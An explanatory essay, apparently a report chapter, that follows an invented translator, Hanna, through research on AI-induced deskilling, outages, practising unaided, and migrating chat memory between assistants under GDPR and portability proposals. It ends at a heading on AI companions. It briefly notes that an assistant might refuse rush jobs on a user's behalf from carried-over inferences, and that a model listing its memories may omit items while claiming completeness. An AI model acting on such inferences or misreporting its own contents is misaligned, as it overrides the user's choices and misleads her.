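When Hanna stops her assistant, its unfinished work becomes hers again. If she can no longer do that work, she will probably restart the assistant, even if she had a good reason to stop it. She also needs the skill while the assistant is working, because she can only overrule a bad translation if she can tell that it is bad. A client who reads no German can't tell whether the assistant has reversed the meaning of a German safety warning. To stop using the assistant for good, Hanna needs to be able to do the work herself, unless another assistant or a hired person can take over.

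Bainbridge described how operators' skills fade when a machine does their work. Recent experiments suggest that using a chatbot can lower people's unaided performance within 15 minutes, but they don't show that the effect lasts.

### Slower work and lost skill

Almost everyone works more slowly without a good tool, and that alone doesn't mean they have lost any skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the immediate difference between working with and without an AI the tool-removal cost. What earlier use of the AI has done to a person's ability is a separate matter. Suppose Hanna translated 3 pages an hour before she had an assistant, manages 5 with it, and manages 2.4 on a day when it is down:

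tool-removal cost = 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 pages an hour

drop from her earlier level = 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 pages an hour

Most of her drop in output that day comes from not having the assistant's help. Only the 0.6 pages could be lost skill, and part of that may be awkwardness that passes by the afternoon. To find out, she would have to measure again after working alone for a week or two. If she is back at 3 pages, the effect was temporary.

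A beginner who learns to translate with an AI assistant has no existing skill to lose, but may never become able to translate alone. Many experiments on AI and skill test people on tasks that are new to them, so these experiments measure slower learning rather than the loss of an existing skill.

### A quarter of an hour with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. One group worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5 chatbot in a sidebar. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave participants three more problems to do alone. A control group did the same problems without AI throughout. There was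 no penalty for wrong answers and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

These are the average shares of the last three problems that people solved or skipped:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
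| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only six of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The comparison therefore left out many of the weakest people in the control group but kept most of those in the AI group.

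In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on three easy fraction problems beforehand and excluded people based on the results. They removed similar shares of the two groups, 11.7% with AI and 12.9% without. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not significant (P = 0.24). There is therefore better evidence that AI makes people perform worse immediately afterwards than that it makes them give up. The reading experiment did find more skipping in the AI group, but it was the smallest of the three experiments.

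How people used the chatbot seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. They also skipped fewer problems than those who took answers, 5% against 13%. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have been more willing to work.

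Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. This effect might wear off in an hour or build up with daily use. They tested people only immediately after removing the chatbot, so their results fit both possibilities. Participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, so they had less reason to keep trying than Hanna, whose clients would notice if she skipped a paragraph.

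### When the help replaces the work

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that used the same kind of task and found no significant harm. In it, 704 people in the United Kingdom practised fractions and then took a test alone. The AI assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if someone asked for it. People who had used this assistant solved 62% of the test problems, against 65% for people who had practised without AI. The uncertainty is wide enough to include a harm as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other.

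Only 39% of the people with the plain version of this assistant ever requested a complete answer. Those who requested complete answers more often did worse on the test, even after the researchers adjusted for people's confidence in doing the task without AI. Having to ask for the answer is a small obstacle, but it may be enough to make many people try the problem first.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the work people do before they ask for help. In the experiment, 124 people solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from five clues. They worked alone at first, then spent 20 minutes with or without access to AI help, then worked alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help revealed the position of one object but took 0.1 or 0.18 of a point off their score.

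Everyone got faster, so nobody in this experiment was losing a skill on average. The question was how much they learned:

| Group | Average requests for help | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The order is what one would expect if easy help slows learning, but the differences are statistically weak. The gap between easy help and no AI is statistically significant only by a lenient test. Wu and colleagues found a stronger pattern, in which people who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for any help improved more. Once the analysis controlled for that share and for initial ability, the number of requests no longer predicted improvement. This suggests that Hanna could consult her assistant often without much harm if she first made a serious attempt.

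Studies of real learners mostly suggest that people learn less when they have AI help. According to Trattner's review, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that secondary school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse on a later exam than students who practised without it. An AI tutor that gave guidance but not solutions removed most of the harm. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers randomly given AI access while learning an unfamiliar code library understood it less well afterwards, although some ways of using the AI seemed to preserve learning.

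Trattner also describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After they began using AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam marks fell. This is much closer to long-term use than a 15-minute session. But the students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have done without it.

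Using AI does not inevitably harm people's ability to work without it, even when that use isn't carefully designed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people diagnosed the cause of a problem, some with AI, and then answered questions about it without AI. Earlier AI use did not lower anyone's results, and it modestly raised those of less educated participants. However, the questions were about the same problem, so participants may have been remembering what the AI had told them.

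### The colonoscopy dispute

None of these experiments shows an expert losing a skill built up over years. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

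If that drop were real and lasting, its cost during an outage would be easy to estimate. A clinic that does 5,000 procedures a year and loses its AI for 2% of them would do 100 without it:

100 × (0.284 − 0.224) = 6

The doctors would find adenomas in six fewer patients than before they started using AI, with a confidence interval of about two to ten patients. Most adenomas never become cancer, so this would not mean six more cancers.

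It is uncertain whether AI caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have had less time for each patient. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and nobody reported how long the doctors had spent looking. A loss of skill would also be expected to reduce the number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly.

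Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' ability to find adenomas without AI at a Japanese centre. The centre had installed AI in half its examination rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it for three years. The team compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without, matched for similar patients. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

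In February 2026 *Endoscopy*, the journal that had published the study, printed an objection by Henry and East, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They noted that the doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small, 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the cancers were large enough for a doctor to see without help. The two groups of patients may therefore have differed in some way the matching had missed. The team still saw no deskilling in its data, but agreed that only large, long studies could settle what AI does for patients.

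Henry and East's objection is serious, but it concerns how well doctors perform with the AI switched on, so it gives no reason to think they had become worse at working without it.

A Norwegian trial took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across:

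| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Three of the experienced doctors found more than before and three found less, which looks like ordinary variation. The confidence interval for this group narrowly excludes a relative drop as large as the one in the Polish study, though the two studies counted different things. The less experienced doctors did better while the AI was on, but they kept no clear benefit after it was removed, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

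Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in timing could explain the conflicting results. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations during a period when they were also using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the Polish doctors did worse because they were used to relying on the AI's marks, and this habit would fade once they stopped using the AI. That would be reassuring about lasting skill, but less so about outages, because a doctor whose AI fails in the middle of a working week has no time for the habit to wear off. Even this temporary effect is uncertain, since the Japanese doctors also alternated between AI and no AI without any visible decline.

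### Bans and outages

Workers sometimes lose access to AI outside of experiments that deliberately remove it, because a government blocks it or a technical fault interrupts it. For example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023, until late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing the public activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain. They used data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' overall output did not change significantly in the first four working days of the ban. Experienced programmers closed slightly fewer routine issues, such as reported bugs. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something in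 the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes, but the increase then faded.

One possible reason beginners did better without ChatGPT is that it was much worse at programming then. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and beginners would have had the most trouble spotting the errors. They also say ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

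Estimates of the ban's effect vary with what researchers count. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper that the 2024 version replaces, reported that programmers affiliated with an organisation were 50% less likely to release new software in the first two working days of the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

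The ban is weak evidence about someone in Hanna's position. ChatGPT had existed for only four months, so few people could have forgotten how to work without it. Programmers could still use GitHub's AI tool, Copilot, or get around the block with software that hides a user's location, and searches for such software jumped. Current AI does far more of a programmer's work, so losing it would probably disrupt their work more.

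Recent outages have drawn plenty of reactions but hardly any measurements. After Anthropic's Claude failed on February 24, 2026, NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reported a startup founder's joke that productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, though he added that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. During another Claude outage the following month, a senior developer at Meta switched to tasks that involved no coding. In Highload's *«Вже не можу писати код вручну»*, he said that he still had the skill, but that using the AI was now easier even for the simplest things. In the terms used above, he was describing a tool-removal cost, though he had not tested his skill by writing any code that day.

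A backup assistant helps only if it is working when the first one fails. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about half an hour of each other, according to the International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. All three were working normally again less than five hours after ChatGPT's trouble began. Hanna could wait that long to translate a manual, but perhaps not to answer a client whose machine had stopped.

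### Attempts, hints and reminders

The easiest countermeasure is to attempt a task before looking at the AI's answer. Hanna could translate a difficult paragraph herself before opening the assistant's version. Wu and colleagues' finding about time spent working alone supports this, although it is a correlation, and people who persist longer may learn faster anyway. The habit also helps with override, because Hanna will have her own view of the paragraph before she sees a fluent alternative, and she can check the places where the two versions differ.

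Asking for hints has better evidence, because Bastani and colleagues assigned students to the tutor at random. The tutor protected students from harm, but they did no better than students who had practised without AI. Maier and colleagues warn that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people can get around the limit by opening an ordinary chatbot. Several products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have a learning mode of this kind. It would suit Hanna when she is learning the vocabulary of a new industry, but would irritate her when she only needs an invoice sent.

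Another approach leaves the AI unrestricted and tells people how they are using it. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw a short note after each problem describing how much of the work the assistant had done and what that meant for their own practice. The notes cut the odds of requesting a complete answer by about half, mainly by making people less likely to request several in a row. After taking one answer, people took the next one too in 70% of cases without the notes and 56% with them. Test scores rose from 0.62 with the plain assistant to 0.67 with the notes, roughly level with the scores of people who had practised without AI, though the evidence for an improvement is modest.

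Giving people more points for doing more of the work themselves reduced their use of the assistant but did not improve their test results. Participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the whole answer. An employer who wants staff to stay competent should probably give them feedback on how they use AI rather than penalise them for using it.

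### Practising without the AI, and writing down the results

People who already have a skill need to keep using it. Bainbridge suggested a regular period of manual work. Trattner cites a 2014 study of airline pilots in automated cockpits, which found that their rarely practised skills had declined, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. For Hanna, this makes interpreting ambiguous instructions more important to practise than typing translations. None of the AI experiments above tested a practice schedule, so how often to practise is a matter of judgement.

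Practising without AI can also harm patients. Suppose the clinic with 5,000 procedures a year had its doctors do one in ten without AI, and that the AI normally adds three percentage points to detection. The doctors would then miss adenomas that the AI would have helped them find in 500 × 0.03 = 15 patients, more than the six that the practice was meant to save during outages. The clinic would do better to have its doctors practise on recorded examinations. But if its doctors were like the experienced Norwegians, whose detection did not improve with AI, unaided practice would not reduce detection. The calculation also leaves out the value of a doctor who notices what the AI has missed on an ordinary day.

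People need a record of their unaided performance because their impressions are unreliable. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game with AI advice and then without it. They held an average of 27.3 discs at the end of the assisted round, while people with no AI held 21.5, but they had no reliable advantage once they played alone. They still rated their own unaided success higher than the other group rated theirs. Those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse without it. Wu and colleagues similarly found that people performed better with AI than they could afterwards without it.

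A useful record for Hanna would take about an hour a month:

1. Choose ordinary work at random, such as one page from each of three recent manuals, and do it without any AI.
2. Write down the time taken, then have a colleague mark the errors without knowing which pages had AI help.
3. Do the same with three comparable pages that she translated with the assistant, so that the difference gives the tool-removal cost.
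4. If the unaided result has fallen clearly below earlier ones, work alone for a few days and repeat the test. A quick recovery points to rustiness, and a lasting gap calls for regular practice.

Ideally, she makes the first entry before she starts using an assistant. If she makes it later, she can still track changes from then on, but she can't tell how much skill she has already lost.

A clinic with few examinations on record can detect only large changes. To have a four in five chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one, it would need roughly 820 unaided examinations from before and 820 from after. A single doctor with 50 of each could easily see the rate rise or fall by six points by chance.

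### Skills that can go

Not every skill is worth practising for an hour a month. People have worried about losing skills to new tools since at least Plato, whose Socrates feared that writing would make people forgetful. Many of the skills people gave up were no great loss. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* replies that a calculator takes over one limited function, while AI can take over judgement. That is true of some uses of AI, but an assistant that sorts Hanna's receipts takes over no judgement she will need later.

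A person can let a skill go if somebody else could do the task in time, or if a delay would do little harm. She must also be able to check the result without the skill, as she can check a total with a spreadsheet, and no other skill she needs should depend on it. Liu and colleagues make this last point about fractions, which seem suited to a calculator but which students need to learn algebra.

The time available matters as much as the skill. People relearn something faster than they first learned it, as *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* acknowledges, but an emergency may not leave them enough time even for that. Hanna might decide as follows:

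| Task | Keep the skill? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Translating safety warnings | Yes, because an error could injure someone and the client can't spot it | Translate one page a week before opening the assistant's draft |
| Checking what has been paid and what is due | Yes, because she needs it on the day the assistant fails | Do one payment run a month by hand |
| Preparing the tax return | Only enough to understand it | Read last year's return and find an accountant who could take over at two weeks' notice |
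| Sorting receipts | No, because they can wait | Nothing |

She should look at the list again when her circumstances change. If the accountant retires or the tax office shortens its deadline, she may have to learn to prepare the return after all.

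## Moving history and memory to another assistant

Hanna can also switch to another assistant rather than take all the work back. But she has to rebuild her context there, which in the earlier invented example took 40 hours by hand and 10 with an import tool. Anthropic opened such a tool to free users of Claude on March 2, 2026, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool* (2026), and Google released one for Gemini on March 26, as Machine Herald (2026) reported. Both tools move only part of what an assistant holds.

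### What there is to move

Hanna's assistant holds five kinds of information about her. Transcripts are the full text of her conversations. Written instructions are rules she has typed into the settings, such as "use British spelling". Stored memories are short notes that the software saves as she talks to it, such as the day her invoices go out. Inferences are conclusions the system has drawn that she never stated, for instance that she dislikes rush jobs. Connections are the permissions that give the assistant access to her email, calendar and bank account.

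The main providers' help pages on moving data deal mostly with transcripts and memories. These pages are OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

| | Take it out | Bring it in | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | ChatGPT and Claude supply a file on request | Gemini accepts that file; Claude and ChatGPT have no equivalent | Chat by chat, or with the whole account |
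| Written instructions | Copy them from the settings | Paste them into the new settings | Erase them in the settings |
| Stored memories | Ask the assistant to list them, or copy them from the settings | Claude and Gemini accept a pasted list | Remove entries in the settings |
| Inferences | Only those the assistant lists when asked | In the same pasted list | Users can remove the ones they can see |
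| Connections | Nothing to export | Connect each account again | Revoke the permission at the bank or email service |

Memories and inferences are hard to separate in practice. Tech Policy Press's 2025 article *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* reported that when a user asked ChatGPT what it knew about their personal life, the answer did not fully match the "Saved memories" in the settings. Someone who exports or deletes only the saved entries may miss some of what shapes the assistant's replies.

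An agent holds more than a chatbot does. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is all the software around the model, including its tools, its memory, the user's files and the limits on what the agent may do. Providers know where they keep chat histories, but the data that customises an agent is richer and much harder to locate. Hanna could probably do without most of her transcripts, but she would still need the rule that no payment over €500 goes out on a Friday.

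### From ChatGPT to Claude

Suppose Hanna wants to move from a personal ChatGPT plan to Claude. She should request her data first, because OpenAI can take up to seven days to send the download link. The link expires after 24 hours and works only while she is signed in to the account she used for the request. If she misses it, she has to ask again and may wait another week. OpenAI also accepts requests through its Privacy Portal, even from people who can't sign in.

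The download is a ZIP file with a viewer for searching her conversations in a browser and a copy of them in JSON, a text format that programs can read. She should look up a few old conversations in it before she deletes anything, since an export can't restore a deleted chat. If she worked for an agency with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise plan, she would have no export button and would have to ask whoever manages the workspace.

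TechRadar's *Claude hit me with a usage limit* explains that Claude imports memories but not conversations, so it can't take in this archive as history. Hanna's second step is therefore to paste a prompt written by Anthropic into ChatGPT. She uses it to ask for every stored memory and anything else learned from past conversations, including her instructions about tone and format, personal details, projects and corrections. The prompt also calls for her own words where possible, no summaries, and a final statement of whether the list is complete.

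ChatGPT's answer to that last question is weak evidence, because a model that leaves something out can also answer that nothing is missing. Hanna can check the list against the saved memories in her settings and add whatever is missing. She should also cut anything out of date. In AI Blew My Mind's *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data*, one user found that most of their saved memories were outdated or irrelevant. The user also called the result of Claude's import tool thin compared with months or years of conversation.

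She then pastes the edited list into Claude's import page. Claude extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries, which she can read and correct. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says this can be done "in under a minute". That is plausible for the pasting, but Anthropic's help page describes the import as experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in the memories. Claude may also drop personal details unrelated to work, because Anthropic designed the memory mainly for work. It would probably keep the details about Hanna's clients, but she might have to add the quarrel with her sister by hand.

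The Decoder's *Anthropic's new prompt forces ChatGPT to reveal everything it knows about you* notes that the list leaves out custom instructions and the prompts inside custom assistants, which OpenAI calls GPTs and Google calls Gems. If Hanna has built one for checking safety warnings, she has to open it, copy its instructions and rebuild it. She has to do the same with the settings and files of any project she keeps in ChatGPT. If she still needs a long conversation, she can upload its file to a new chat. OpenAI describes this method for conversations moved into ChatGPT, where the file serves as reference only in that chat.

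Running the two assistants side by side for a few weeks is a sensible precaution for drafts and questions. It is risky for payments because neither assistant has the other's list of paid invoices, so both might pay the same one. Hanna should revoke the old assistant's bank access before she grants it to the new one.

### Google's import, and who can use it

Gemini's memory import works in nearly the same way. The user pastes a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, then pastes the reply back into Gemini. Users can also import whole chat histories by uploading the ZIP files that ChatGPT and Claude export, up to 5 GB each and five a day, and continue the old conversations in Gemini. The import may take up to a day. If it stops halfway, Google advises deleting the partial import and starting again.

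A full history preserves details that a list of memories omits, such as why Hanna chose one German term over another. It also brings over everything she would have cut from a list. Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. If Hanna had pasted clients' confidential manuals into ChatGPT, importing her history would disclose them to a second company, and deleting the chats afterwards would not undo the disclosure.

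She may not have the choice, because as of April 2026 Google did not offer either import in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or to people with work, school or supervised accounts. Europeans could not use the most complete import tool, even though they have some of the strongest legal rights to take their data out of a service.

OpenAI had no comparable importer when Google's appeared. This fits the economics of switching costs, since an importer helps a company win customers from its rivals, and the company with the most users has the least to gain from that. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta now also accepts chat files from other services.

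### A common format, vetted recipients and a filter

Hanna's move depends on a model's account of its own memory and on her patience with copying and pasting. The Data Transfer Initiative, a nonprofit that works with technology companies on moving personal data between services, proposes a more orderly way in *The path forward for AI personal data portability*. It argues that users should be able to download their data in a well-documented format or have one AI service send it directly to another.

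The first part of the proposal in the Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* is a conversation schema, an agreed format for exported chats. It covers messages, context and metadata, such as when each message was sent. Without a shared format, each service needs a separate converter for every other service's files, so six services would need 6 × 5 = 30 converters. A shared format would reduce that to 12, because each service would need only one converter for sending and one for receiving.

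The organisation concedes that AI may make much of this unnecessary, because an importer that can read any format doesn't need an agreed one. That is probably true for transferring the gist of a conversation. A schema still makes missing messages easier to detect, because an ordinary program can compare the number of messages in the old and new files. A model reading an unfamiliar file may skip part of it without anyone noticing. The schema describes conversations, so it would not carry over an agent's permissions or its arrangement of files.

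The second part is a trust registry, which vets the companies that receive data in direct transfers. Nobody vets the destination when Hanna pastes her memories into a text box instead. According to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability*, the registry checks that a recipient will store the data securely, will not abuse it, and has consent screens that accurately describe how it will use the data. The registry has finished its pilot, but the Initiative is still working out what vetting should involve for transfers between AI services.

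Another problem is that people can't easily choose what to bring. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, has a free tool for this called Selective Memory. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and uses simple keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or the user's location. The user decides which conversations to keep and which passages to black out, and the tool saves the result as a new file to upload elsewhere.

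CDT presents the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt the big AI companies to act, and it has practical limits. Users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one at a time. Reviewing 1,000 conversations at 15 seconds each would take Hanna just over four hours. Keyword rules also miss context. A message about her sister might contain no word about health or money and still be the one she least wants to share. Tech and Social Cohesion points out that in Goma or Aleppo, a mention of religion or a protest could be more dangerous than a medical detail. Because the tool cleans transcripts, it helps with a move to a service that imports them, but Claude does not.

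Another group of proposals would keep the memory outside any one assistant. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a hub that holds a user's conversations, summaries and records of tool use, and that different AI applications can read and write to with permission. Hanna would change assistants by granting access to the new one and withdrawing it from the old. If such hubs aren't widely adopted, the paper suggests penalties for any company that forces customers to use its own memory store. A hub would make leaving an assistant much easier, but Hanna would depend on the hub, and a thief would need to break into only one place to steal her records.

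### What the law gives

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people the right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company, in a structured and machine-readable format, and to pass it to another company. They can have the first company send it directly to the second where this is technically feasible. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

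"Provided" data includes what Hanna typed and uploaded, and what the service observed about her, such as when she used it. *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (The AI Downside, 2026) explains that it excludes what the system inferred or generated, so the assistant's own outputs often fall outside the right. For example, Hanna can take the fact that she refuses rush jobs with her under Article 20 if she told the assistant about it, but not if the assistant worked it out from her behaviour. Article 15 gives her a separate right to see data about her, including inferences, but doesn't require a format that another assistant can use.

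Another weakness of the law is that Article 20 does not oblige the new provider to accept the data. Direct transfers remain rare even among companies that offer downloads, and the Data Transfer Initiative doubts that technical difficulty can still explain this. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that the law's idea of portability still favours the companies that hold data over the people the data describes.

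The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, requiring the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give users free and effective data portability, with continuous access in real time. That would suit a memory that changes daily much better than a file that arrives after a week. However, the duty covers only services that the European Commission has designated. The Commission can designate virtual assistants, but in March 2026 the Open Markets Institute and others were still calling on it to designate assistants and chatbots. Until it does, the duty doesn't cover standalone assistants, although it may cover an AI feature built into a designated service, such as a search engine. The EU has separate rules for businesses that switch cloud suppliers.

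### Who should get the inferences

The limit in Article 20 matters because inferences may be the most useful part of an assistant's memory. Hanna never wrote down how formal she is with each client, but the old assistant learned it from a year of corrected drafts. If those inferences don't transfer, she has to correct the new assistant's drafts again. The Data Transfer Initiative therefore wants portability to cover any personal data that a service uses to customise its behaviour, but not model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training data.

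Providers can object that they did the work of drawing the inferences and that a rival would benefit without doing any. This objection is weaker for an inference written as a sentence, such as "prefers short replies", because the sentence reveals almost nothing about how a company builds its memory. A numerical profile might reveal more, but it would probably be useless in another company's system, so Hanna loses little if it isn't transferred.

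Other people's privacy is a harder objection to exporting memory. Hanna's assistant may have concluded from her side of the quarrel that her sister drinks too much. Her sister never agreed to that conclusion and can't correct it, and exporting it gives it to a second company. Under Article 20, portability must not harm the rights of others, but the article doesn't specify how to separate Hanna's data from her sister's when both are in the same sentence.

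Inferences can also be wrong. If the new assistant stores a mistaken guess as fact, Hanna may later struggle to tell where it came from. Numeric Citizen's blog post *A Case for “ChatGPT Takeout”* suggests exporting inferred traits as an optional package, labelled and kept apart from saved memories and settings. This seems the best compromise, because Hanna could read the guesses, delete those about her sister and import the rest. Anthropic's prompt already covers both memories and learned context, but it puts them in one list without labelling the guesses.

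### Theft, and the case for starting afresh

An export file that makes it easy to switch assistants is also useful to anyone who steals it. Proton, a privacy company with its own AI assistant, offers a free tool that analyses the 200 most recent prompts in a ChatGPT or Claude export. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026) reports that the tool found 47 pieces of the reviewer's personal information, many of them in questions that had seemed harmless individually. TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool* reports that the results included a section on the reviewer's finances, which they had never explicitly described, a record of injuries over several months, and an invented family section. Proton has an interest in alarming people about its rivals, but a criminal could run the same analysis on a stolen file.

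OpenAI's short-lived link and sign-in requirement give the archive some protection until it is on Hanna's laptop. After that, she can encrypt it, or delete it when she no longer needs it. Neither safeguard applies to the memory prompt. Anyone at her unlocked computer can paste the prompt into ChatGPT and read the reply at once. A provider could ask for the password again before answering such a request, with little inconvenience to honest users.

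Besides the risk of theft, the quality of the memory is a reason to transfer less of it. According to The Decoder, people who use one account for many topics are better off with memory switched off, because they then control what information the chatbot draws on. A faithful import could also carry over relational schema lock-in, so that the new assistant refuses rush jobs on Hanna's behalf just as the old one did.

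She can choose what to move. Her glossary, her written instructions and a page about each current client would probably cover most of her work, and she knows they are all correct. She can leave behind the old inferences and the conversations about her sister. If she keeps the export as a private archive, she can still look up what she left out, so she loses less by starting fresh than it seems.

### Twenty questions

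Hanna can test how well a move worked by asking both assistants the same 20 questions about herself. She should write the questions and the correct answers from her own records before the import, because the old assistant may be wrong too. She should ask each question in a new chat so that one answer can't help with the next. She should also ask the new assistant the questions once before the import, to see which ones it can answer by guessing.

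In this invented result, the new assistant could answer none of them beforehand:

| Subject | Questions | Old assistant right | New assistant right | New assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and format | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Clients and terminology | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Payments and deadlines | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Family | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes in the past month | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 10 | 2 |

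The new assistant's ten correct answers were all to questions that the old one had also answered correctly:

share carried over = 10 ÷ 18 ≈ 56%

Hanna had deliberately left her family out, so the three questions about them don't count as failures. Without those questions, the share is 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%. The three zeros are a good sign, because they suggest that the information she removed did not reach the new assistant another way.

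The two wrong answers deserve more attention than the eight questions the new assistant couldn't answer. If it has no payment date for a supplier, it can ask her, but if it has last year's date, it may pay late without asking. She should correct those entries first, then upload the glossary and repeat the questions on clients and terminology. She should also give both assistants a real task, such as a reply to a difficult client, because an assistant can recite a rule about tone and still not follow it.

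She should close the old account only after this. OpenAI's *What are the Data Controls settings?* lists permanent account deletion among the options. She can confirm that the account no longer opens, but not that every copy of her data is gone. *Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), which proposes an open standard for AI memory, points out that users currently have no way to prove that a provider has deleted what its assistant remembered.

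## Letting people leave an AI companion

Hanna has moved her glossary and client notes to a new assistant, but she still opens the old one in the evenings to talk about her sister. At those times, it serves as an AI companion. She stays for the conversation, and the provider's software writes half of it, including the reply she gets when she tries to leave.

She might want to close one chat, stay away for a month, stop paying or delete her account, and each of these needs its own way out. (Endings that a provider imposes on its users raise different problems.)

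### How companions answer a goodbye

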